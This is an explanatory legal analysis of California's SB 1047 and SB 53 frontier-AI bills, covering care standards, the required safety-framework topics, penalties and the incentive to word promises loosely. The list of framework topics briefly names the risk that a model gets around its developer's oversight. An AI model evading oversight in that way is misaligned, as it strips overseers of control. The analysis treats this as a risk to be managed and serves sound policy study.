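The phrase "reasonable assurance" has a longer history in other fields. Auditors seek reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, since auditors check samples and fraudsters can forge records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor to operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety.

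Auditors have rules on sampling, and reactor engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, but AI developers had no rules or data as settled as these. In both older fields, companies must also satisfy someone outside the company, whereas under SB 1047 the developer would have been the first to judge whether it had reasonable assurance.

### What reasonable care means in negligence law

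Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence, the part of civil law that deals with carelessness. Calvin defines it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court judges the defendant's conduct against this standard, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

Much therefore depends on whether the danger was foreseeable. The spring drafts defined a foreseeable risk only for the limited duty exemption, and the definition was dropped along with that exemption, so the final text left the courts to decide what was foreseeable.

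Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $300,000 test would reliably catch a weakness that could lead to $500 million of damage. If the chance of that damage is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer should run the test. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50,000 and the developer can skip it. For a new kind of model, nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so the formula explains the reasoning better than it predicts a verdict.

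Industry custom is also relevant, but it is not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### A model that passes every test its rivals use

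Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from the earlier sections, runs every test that its rivals run, and Larch passes them all. None of those tests checks whether someone could make a pathogen by connecting the model to software for planning laboratory work. Four months after release, a group uses Larch in this way to make a pathogen that kills hundreds of people.

Under reasonable assurance, a court would ask whether the tests and results named in the protocol justified confidence that Larch posed no unreasonable risk. Rivals' practices would help the developer's case only if their tests were good. The June text also required the protocol to explain how testing dealt with later modifications, including combinations of the model with other software. Tests that ignored such combinations would be hard to defend, although the developer could reply that the bill did not demand certainty.

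Under reasonable care, the court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have done more. The rivals' tests would count in the developer's favour. But if a published paper had described the danger before release, and a test for it was affordable, the developer would probably lose, as the tug owners did. If no one had thought of the combination, the developer would probably win.

Reasonable assurance and reasonable care differ most when everyone knows that the available tests are poor and no one has better ones. A developer in that position lacks reasonable assurance, which is a reason not to go ahead. Under reasonable care, it can argue in its defence that it used the best methods anyone had.

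### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

The California Legislature's final text also kept the June ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. The ban did not mention care. The June version covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The final version was somewhat narrower, covering an unreasonable risk that a model "will cause or materially enable" such harm.

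Under a literal reading, a careful developer could violate the ban. If Larch carried an unreasonable risk on the day of its release, the developer broke the rule even if no sensible test would have revealed the risk. A court might have avoided this result by deciding that whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what the developer could have known, a question the bill left open.

The ban would have mattered most when a developer had found a serious danger and could not fix it. Under a duty of care alone, the developer might defend releasing the model by arguing that it had installed the best safeguards available. SB 53 has no equivalent to the ban, which ruled out that defense by prohibiting release if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

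### Why the sponsors changed the standard

Calvin says the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and developers could not foresee every potential harm. He says the change clarified the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk and introduced the most common standard in existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

The reasonable assurance standard explicitly did not require certainty, so replacing it conceded too much to critics who said the bill demanded guarantees. Brookings points out that opponents described the standard as a duty to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, and that researchers at Caltech called the confidence it required "virtually impossible". Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped get the standard removed.

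Calvin's reason is more persuasive against the requirement to name sufficient tests in advance. If developers cannot foresee how a model will behave, they can hardly know before training which results would justify confidence in it. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, made a similar complaint in a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and that applying the policy to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic also thought it impractical to describe every test in reproducible detail before a training run lasting several months.

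In response, the August amendments instead required developers to record their specific tests and results before release. Anthropic had wanted the state to go further and leave the protocol's content entirely to developers, but the final text still set requirements for it.

### Did the change weaken the bill?

Brookings thinks reasonable assurance probably required more care and confidence than reasonable care does, and expects the change to make safety less rigorous but the law more certain. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls reasonable care "a more relaxed standard", although he supported the amended bill. A comparison of the texts mostly supports these views.

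| Subject | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Following it provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Its measures, if successful, would meet the duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing one |
| Tests in the protocol | Specific tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk |
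| Safeguards before release | Implement reasonable safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Banned if the risk is unreasonable |

The second row shows the clearest loss. A developer that specifies the passing results before training has trouble loosening that standard later. Under the final text, the developer could look at Larch's results first and then decide they were good enough. The duty to have safeguards changed much less because it had always depended on what was reasonable.

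AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under tort law, and Brookings concludes that SB 1047 mostly clarified what that duty means for frontier models. This reassured companies worried about new burdens, but it also suggests that the new standard added little. According to thezvi, a negligent developer would probably lose heavily in court after a catastrophe with or without the bill. He thinks the main differences under the bill would be that the court could consider the developer's protocol and risk assessment, and that the Attorney General would clearly be entitled to sue.

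The bill would still have settled how far a developer is responsible for a crime that someone else commits with its model, which ordinary negligence law leaves uncertain. In its July letter, Anthropic compared AI models with laptops. A court would not blame a laptop's maker for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the maker cannot realistically prevent such misuse. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) praised the amended bill for making clear that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse.

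Another California bill addresses a related gap. Under that bill, according to an analysis by the state Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer sued over harm from its AI could not defend itself by saying that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. An injured person would still have to show that the developer was at fault.

A statutory duty can also apply before anyone is hurt, whereas a negligence claim normally requires an injury. The August limit on penalties, which Brookings calls the most significant amendment, probably weakened this early enforcement more than the new standard did. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to comply, before any harm occurred, but the developer could now defend weak tests by showing that its competitors' tests were no better.

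Some opponents thought the amendments had barely changed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) quotes Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who called them "more about optics than substance". He objected that they did little for universities and open-source developers, and was not addressing whether they lowered the standard of safety. In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged more "flexibility and clarity" but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

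### The four factors

The final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer's performance on them would not settle the question by itself.

The first was the quality of the safety and security protocol. If Larch's protocol called for a single afternoon of biological testing, the developer could not defend itself just by proving that it had done the testing. The second was how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed the protocol. This would count against a company that promised months of testing and stopped after a week. The bill made such lapses easier to spot by requiring the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

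The third factor compared the quality and implementation of a developer's protocol with those of other developers' protocols for comparably powerful models. This brought industry custom into the statute, and because developers had to publish redacted protocols, outsiders could have made part of the comparison. A better test at one company would make its rivals' protocols look inferior, but if every company's protocol was poor, the comparison would favour them all and a court would have to rely on the other factors.

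The fourth was the quality and rigour of the developer's investigation, documentation, evaluation and management of the risks. This covered the work itself as well as the protocol. For Larch, a court could ask how much time the hired biologists had, how skilled they were, and what the company did when a result looked odd.

The factors seem to have developed from Anthropic's July letter. In it, Anthropic proposed that after a catastrophe, the quality of a company's protocol should be a factor in judging reasonable care, and described protocols as public documents recording what companies believe reasonable care to be. The final bill did not limit the factors to cases where a catastrophe had happened, so they would also have applied when the Attorney General sought an injunction before one.

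There was some circularity in this. The protocol had to describe measures that would amount to reasonable care, and a court would judge the developer's care partly by the protocol. Anthropic's August letter raised a practical version of the problem: the bill's outside auditors would have to measure compliance with all its requirements, including the language about reasonable care. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test on the promised date much more easily than whether a reasonable company would have run a different one. (Whether such terms were also too vague to enforce is a separate, constitutional question.)

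Still, the factors made it hard for a developer to protect itself by promising little. A modest protocol is easy to follow, so it would do well on the second factor, but it would do badly on the first and probably the third. SB 53 has no such factors. At a committee hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener described it as "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". Larch's protocol would have been evidence of whether the company had been careful enough under SB 1047, whereas SB 53 measures compliance against the company's own framework.

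## What SB 53 makes a developer write, publish and follow

SB 53 lists the subjects that a frontier AI framework must discuss, and the developer decides what to promise on each of them.

### Where the duty to publish came from

SB 1047 already required developers to publish a safety plan. The August 2024 amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have received a copy of each developer's safety and security protocol. The final text the Legislature passed required a developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of its protocol and send that copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

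The publication requirement probably came when it did because the Division had been eliminated, and publishing the protocols would let outside researchers do some of the reading the Division would have done. The legislature could still have let the Attorney General, who had replaced the Division as the recipient, keep the protocols confidential. It even exempted his copies from the public records law.

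SB 1047 tied the protocol to a model and required the developer to have it in place before training began, whereas SB 53 ties the framework to the company. A developer needs a framework as soon as it counts as a large frontier developer, which can happen when it starts training its first frontier model. The framework applies to all the developer's frontier models.

### The ten topics

The enacted statute, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer must write one, implement it, comply with it and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of these:

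1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
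5. using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output) against unauthorised changes or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
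9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all of this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The word "approaches" applies to every topic on the list. The fifth topic, for example, requires a developer to describe how it approaches using outsiders to assess its frontier models, but does not require an outside assessment of every model. A developer could meet this requirement by writing that it hires an independent laboratory for each release, or that it relies on its own staff for now and reconsiders the question every year.

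On the first topic, a developer likewise has to explain how it approaches incorporating outside standards, but it does not have to adopt any particular standard. In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also reads the bill this way, saying that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

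Some topics are harder to answer with a plain no. The second topic refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which seems to assume that the developer has some. A company that said it had none would risk a lawsuit, and it would be legally safer with a threshold so vague that nobody could say when a model had crossed it.

### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. SB 1047 had the same 30-day deadline but did not require a justification.

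The statute does not say what counts as a good justification. A developer that halves its testing period could write that its tests have become more efficient, or that its competitors test for less time, and either would be a justification if true. The requirement still has some use because the company has to give a reason publicly, and journalists, employees and rival developers can dispute it.

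The 30 days also start when the company makes the change. So a company could weaken a rule on Monday, release a model under the weaker rule on Tuesday, and publish the change and the reason for it three weeks later. The statute doesn't specify which version the company must follow in the meantime.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report contains seven items: the developer's website, a way for a person to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is directly about the model's dangers, although the restrictions might indicate some.

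A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

A developer can put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical documents that companies often publish with a new model.

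The report depends on the framework in two ways. First, it covers the assessments the framework requires, so if the framework requires a single biology test, the developer can summarise that test and say nothing about others. Second, under the framework's sixth topic, the developer must explain how it determines when a modified model needs a new report. A company that sets a high threshold could release many updates after publishing just one report.

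"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It doesn't include giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The public does not see these summaries. The developer must send them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the office in writing.

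The phrase "any assessment" leaves a gap, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The tenth topic partly closes this gap by requiring the developer to publish its approach to assessing these risks. If the developer promised to assess them quarterly, it has to do so.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the three-month schedule unnecessary in a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. They also objected to the rule on redactions. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the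 redaction protects. The groups thought it would be better not to require disclosure of such information in the first place.

### Which duties bind which developers

The split between the two kinds of developer runs through the whole act.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and review it every year |
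| Report with a new model | Seven basic facts | Summaries of risk assessments, results, outside involvement and other steps |
| Internal use | None | Regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and its management | Also banned on whether the developer follows its framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | Nothing further |
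| Employees who report dangers | No retaliation, and clear notice of their rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented model from the earlier sections, had revenue of $400 million last year. Larch used 2 × 10^26 operations, so the company is a frontier developer and must publish the seven facts and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't need a framework, and it can release Larch without telling the public whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with pathogens. If revenue passes $500 million this year, the company will need a framework in January.

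The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill should apply according to a model's risk and not its developer's size, since small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They could quote the expert working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, which cautioned in its report against thresholds based on generic facts about a company. This is a fair criticism of the law's coverage, but they also complained in their letter about costs for responsible innovators, and extending the framework duty to every frontier developer would add to those costs. In its findings, the legislature concedes that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

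### From "in specific detail" to "approaches"

The framework got its present form in the last two weeks before the bill passed. In July 2025 the document was still called a safety and security protocol, as in SB 1047, and the draft required developers to describe its contents "in specific detail". The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July, with its own amendments, shows what this would have involved. A developer would have had to state:

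- the actions it would take when a model reached each of its thresholds;
- the degree to which outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments;
- the extent to which it would use third parties, and how;
- whether it could promptly shut down the copies of a model that it controlled;
- the schedule, in days, on which it would report its assessments of internal use.

Even this draft did not require specific safety measures. A developer that could not shut down its models could comply by saying so. But the draft's questions were narrower, so a vague answer to "how many days?" would be easy to spot.

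The July draft also used the words "how, if at all", but only for the exclusion of models from the protocol. A developer could exclude a model by explaining that it did not pose a material catastrophic risk, and the committee tightened this to models "incapable" of posing one. The option looks a little like SB 1047's limited duty exemption, without the sworn certificate. The September amendments removed it and applied the framework to the developer's frontier models. The enacted law is therefore stricter on this point for the largest models, although the same amendments also took models below the computing threshold out of the bill.

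The successive bill digests on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site show that the September changes came in two steps. The first dropped a planned requirement for outside audits but kept the protocol and the wording "specific detail". The second replaced the protocol with the framework, and "describes in specific detail" with "describes how the large frontier developer approaches". On the day the bill cleared the legislature, Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still described a duty to publish "safety and security protocols".

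The transparency report lost even more than the framework did. Under the July text, a developer would have had to explain why its evidence supported its results, why and how it decided to deploy the model, and the limitations of its assessments. It would also have had to disclose how much access third parties had before release, whether they were independent, and what the company had forbidden them to say. The enacted law reduces all this to summaries and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Readers could have followed the company's argument for releasing the model and looked for weak steps in the July version of the report, but they may now learn only what the company tested and what it found.

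The same round of changes removed the requirement to make assessments of internal use public. The July version of the bill would have required the developer to publish them on its website. The committee had thought this particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

The September changes also added an annual review and topics on outside standards and internal governance. The July text required developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a protocol, and the enacted text inserts "comply with". This made the duty to follow the document more explicit, although the document itself could become less precise.

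| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Level of detail | Objective, and specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer followed it | "Specific detail" | None stated |
| What the measures must achieve | Meet the duty of reasonable care, if they work | No set standard | No set standard |
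| Duty to follow it | Implement as written | Implement | Implement and comply |
| After a material change | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days, with a justification | Publish within 30 days, with a justification |

SB 1047's rule on detail was the most demanding of the three because a commitment had to be specific enough for honest outsiders to agree on whether the company had kept it. "We test rigorously for biological risks" would have failed that test, while "At least three biologists test each model for two weeks" would have passed. The July draft's requirement of "specific detail" was similar but gave no way to decide what was specific enough.

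SB 1047 still left developers to choose their methods. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, stresses that the bill did not prescribe specific ways to achieve adequate cybersecurity or carry out a shutdown. But the methods had to be reasonable, and the protocol had to describe them in enough detail for someone else to check that the developer had put them in place.

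### Does SB 53 set any minimum quality?

A few phrases in the statute might support a minimum standard for frameworks. The strongest candidate is the definition of a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page announcing that the company has no such procedures would not meet that definition. The penalty clause also covers a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework that skipped cybersecurity, for example, would not be compliant. Courts must interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which could help the Attorney General against a developer that had obviously written its framework to mean nothing.

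The law requires a developer to have procedures and to cover all ten topics, but it contains no general test of whether the procedures are any good. The lack of a test is explicit for transparency reports, where developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

The committee seems to have noticed the change. In its July analysis, it wrote that the protocol would ensure that large developers "maintain a baseline standard of safety practices". In September, it used the same sentence to describe the framework, but referred only to "a baseline standard of transparency for their processes". In their letter, the industry groups thanked the legislature for changing the level of detail required in the framework, but they still objected to the bill's "highly detailed requirements".

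The legislature found that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but that some developers' reporting is inconsistent or insufficient, and it concluded that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The enacted duty is mandatory and standardises the headings, but it does not fully meet that need because two companies can define their thresholds in ways that nobody can compare.

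Anthropic supported the bill on different grounds, arguing in its letter to the legislature that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a good argument for requiring frameworks to exist and stay public, but a weaker one about their content, because a developer under competitive pressure can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Whether this requirement deters developers enough depends on how much they mind the public reading their reasons.

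### Two entries that would both comply

Suppose now that Larch's developer has passed $500 million in revenue and is writing the part of its framework on biological weapons. A cautious lawyer might draft this:

> We treat a model as high-risk if it could meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Before release, our safety team runs the tests it considers appropriate and reviews the results. We apply mitigations in proportion to the risk and consult outside experts where we believe they would help.

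The company's biologists might prefer this one:

> A model crosses our threshold if volunteers using it complete at least twice as many steps of a laboratory task, set by outside virologists, as volunteers using only a search engine. Before release, three outside biologists test the model for six weeks, including two weeks with a copy we fine-tuned on the missing biology papers. If the model crosses the threshold, we do not release it until a second trial, with safeguards in place, shows that it no longer does. The head of safety signs the decision, and we publish the results of both trials.

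Both describe how the developer approaches thresholds, mitigations, the decision to release and the use of third parties, so both would probably satisfy SB 53 on those topics. The first would have failed SB 1047's rule on objective requirements, because no outsider could say whether the tests had been "appropriate". It would also have been hard to defend as "specific detail" under the July draft.

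If the company publishes the second entry and gives the biologists only five weeks, it has broken the law and may owe a penalty. If it publishes the first, it can decide that outside biologists would add no value, proceed without them, and still be following its framework.

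## How the law holds a developer to its own framework

Under SB 53, the state enforces the safety framework that a developer writes for itself. The law doesn't require the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, to promise six weeks of outside testing, but if the developer makes that promise in its framework, it must provide the testing.

The case for this technique is that AI companies know far more than the state about testing and controlling their models. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. The enacted text specifies the companies' role in much more detail than the government's.

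### Four grounds for a penalty

The penalty section of the California Legislature's enacted text applies only to large frontier developers and lists four violations.

| Violation | What the Attorney General has to show | Does an honest and reasonable mistake excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document | The document was due, and it was missing or lacked required content | No |
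| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | What the company said, and why it was materially false or misleading | Yes |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | The company discovered the incident and missed the deadline | No |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | What the framework required, and what the company did | No |

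The first ground for a penalty covers the framework, the transparency reports and the confidential summaries about internal use. It does not cover the yearly review of the framework, so a company that failed to do it would violate SB 53 without owing a penalty, unless the company had also promised the review in its framework.

SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty does not apply to them. To enforce those duties, the Attorney General would need another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. SB 53 preserves existing remedies, but a court would have to decide whether the Unfair Competition Law can be used this way.

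The $1 million ceiling applies to each violation, but the statute doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose Larch's developer skips a promised outside test and then reports that outsiders tested the model. The skipped test and the false statement look like two violations, with a maximum penalty of $2 million. But if the company keeps Larch on the market for a month without the test, it is unclear whether it has broken its framework once or thirty times. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that what constitutes a violation of a developer's own framework "remains legally unclear".

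### What the state has to prove

In a civil case, the Attorney General must generally show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. To show that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General would first establish that the company was a large frontier developer and identify which version of the framework applied, then compare what the company promised with what it did.

He doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or that the missing precaution would have prevented harm. The text also doesn't require him to show that the company broke its promise intentionally or carelessly. If the outside laboratory cancelled at the last minute and the company released Larch anyway, the company still failed to comply. The reason might affect the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A judge might also refuse to penalise a trivial lapse, such as a promised test that ended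 an hour early, although the statute doesn't require a breach of the framework to be material.

The good-faith defence protects a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the laboratory's invoice shows six weeks of testing on Larch, but the staff were away for one of them. If the company relies on the invoice and announces that it kept its promise, the defence probably covers the announcement, but the company has still broken its framework by allowing only five weeks of testing. An executive who made the same announcement without checking any record might be honest, but would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

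The ban on false statements also extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires. A chief executive's interview or a sales presentation could violate it. (How the First Amendment treats such statements is a question for a later section.)

A breach may be harder to detect than to prove. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

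Because breaking the framework violates SB 53, an employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected breach to the Attorney General with protection from retaliation. Other employees can rely on California's older whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires a company that redacts part of its framework to keep the full text for five years, so the company cannot easily destroy evidence of what it promised. However, the act gives the Attorney General no specific right to see that text, so he would have to obtain it through his general powers to investigate.

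The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the act does not let private parties sue for noncompliance. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but a customer who relied on a safety promise that the developer broke would need a claim under some other law.

### Two promises in court

Suppose Larch's framework contains this sentence:

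> We will not release a model above threshold X before an outside test.

The framework defines X as a score of 60 on a named biology test. Larch scores 71 in March. The company releases it on 1 April, but an outside laboratory doesn't start testing it until 12 April. The Attorney General can prove the breach with the score, the release date and the laboratory's contract, without explaining any virology to the judge. The company cannot defend itself by showing that Larch later passed the laboratory's test.

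The company's lawyers would look for ambiguity in the framework's wording. They might argue that a consultant's two-day trial in February was an outside test, or that the April launch was a preview and not a release. A court can settle such disputes by reading the framework and hearing how the company used the terms. The drafters could have prevented most of them by adding a sentence or two.

The company's better option was to delete the promise before 1 April. It would then have had 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. This would probably have been lawful if the company really made the change before the release, so an investigator would want dated records of the decision. A change made on 2 April would not undo the breach.

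Now suppose the framework contains this sentence instead:

> We will consider appropriate mitigations.

The company releases Larch with no safeguards against biological misuse. To prove a breach, the Attorney General must show that nobody considered any. The company produces the minutes of a twenty-minute meeting, which record that staff discussed two filters and judged neither appropriate. On the ordinary meaning of its promise, the company has kept it. Expert evidence that both filters were cheap and effective would show that the company made a bad decision, but not that it broke its promise to consider safeguards.

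The developer could still break this promise by not holding such a discussion, and it would also make a false statement if it then claimed to have held one. But any company can avoid both mistakes with basic scheduling and legal advice.

### What happened with privacy policies

California had used this technique before. Its Online Privacy Protection Act, passed in 2003, requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must state, among other things, what kinds of information the site collects and who it may share that information with. A site that departs from its own policy violates the act.

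SB 53 is in the same division of the Business and Professions Code as the privacy act and closely resembles it, but is stricter about breaches. A website that departs from its privacy policy violates the privacy act only if it does so knowingly and willfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53 sets no such condition for a developer that departs from its framework. It also has no equivalent of the 30 days that the privacy act gives a site to post a missing policy after being notified.

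The privacy act sets no minimum level of privacy. A site can lawfully announce that it shares everything with advertisers, and it has a reason to describe its practices broadly so that it can change them without violating its own policy. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an average American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited, so ordinary readers can't put much pressure on companies. Readers of safety frameworks can probably put more pressure on developers, since there are only about a dozen frameworks and specialists read them closely.

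The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces companies' privacy promises under a general ban on deceptive business practices. It must show that a claim or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. In 1998 it brought its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. It alleged that the company had passed on members' information without permission after promising not to.

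The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to mislead. In 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of subscribers to its Prozac reminder service by sending them all a message that listed every address. The FTC treated the company's privacy promises as deceptive because Eli Lilly had not taken appropriate steps to keep them, such as training and supervising staff. Eli Lilly settled in 2002.

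A company can be sued for deception even over a vague promise. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times, the FTC sued over its privacy policy, which had promised standard industry practices and commercially reasonable efforts. In 2014 a federal judge allowed the deception claim to proceed, and Wyndham settled the following year without a final ruling. The claim was plausible because a court can compare a company's security with what its industry normally does. "We will use industry-standard mitigations" would therefore expose an AI developer to more legal risk than "we will consider appropriate mitigations", although frontier AI has fewer settled practices to compare against.

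The FTC can already act against an AI developer that breaks a public safety promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the agency might use this power to enforce the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made with the White House. But a customer choosing a chatbot to write emails may not care how the developer tests whether it helps with pathogens, which makes it harder to show that a broken promise about those tests was material to consumers. SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework even if no customer has read them.

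The FTC also usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 followed alleged violations of a 2012 order. California can seek a penalty the first time a developer breaches its framework, but the amount is far smaller than Facebook's.

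### The incentive to write loosely

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have similar models. Alder promises six weeks of outside testing and provides five. Birch promises to test "as appropriate" and tests for two days. Alder owes a penalty for breaking its promise and Birch does not, even though Alder tested far more thoroughly.

SB 53 penalises a company for failing to do what its framework promises. A company can avoid the penalty by doing more or by promising less, and the second option costs less. A specific promise is risky even for a company that intends to keep it, because equipment fails, contractors cancel and nobody knows what next year's model will need. A lawyer concerned only with penalties would therefore remove every number from the framework.

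Still, a $1 million penalty is small for these companies. One with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in almost $10 million a week. If a promised test would delay an important release by a week, the penalty alone may not persuade the company to wait. It is also a weak reason to rewrite a whole framework. The incentive to comply probably comes as much from the lawsuit, the bad publicity and the risk that someone injured by the model would use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

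SB 53 gives companies another reason to word their frameworks loosely, but they were already doing so before California threatened to penalise them. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development. The researchers accept that this flexibility may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain, but conclude that it prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has kept its commitments.

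ARI concludes that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. Several pressures work in the opposite direction, some much more strongly than others.

A company must address the required topics, so it cannot say nothing, but it can cover every one of them with sentences like the one about considering mitigations. ARI claims in its critique that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This seems overstated, given how the statute defines a framework.

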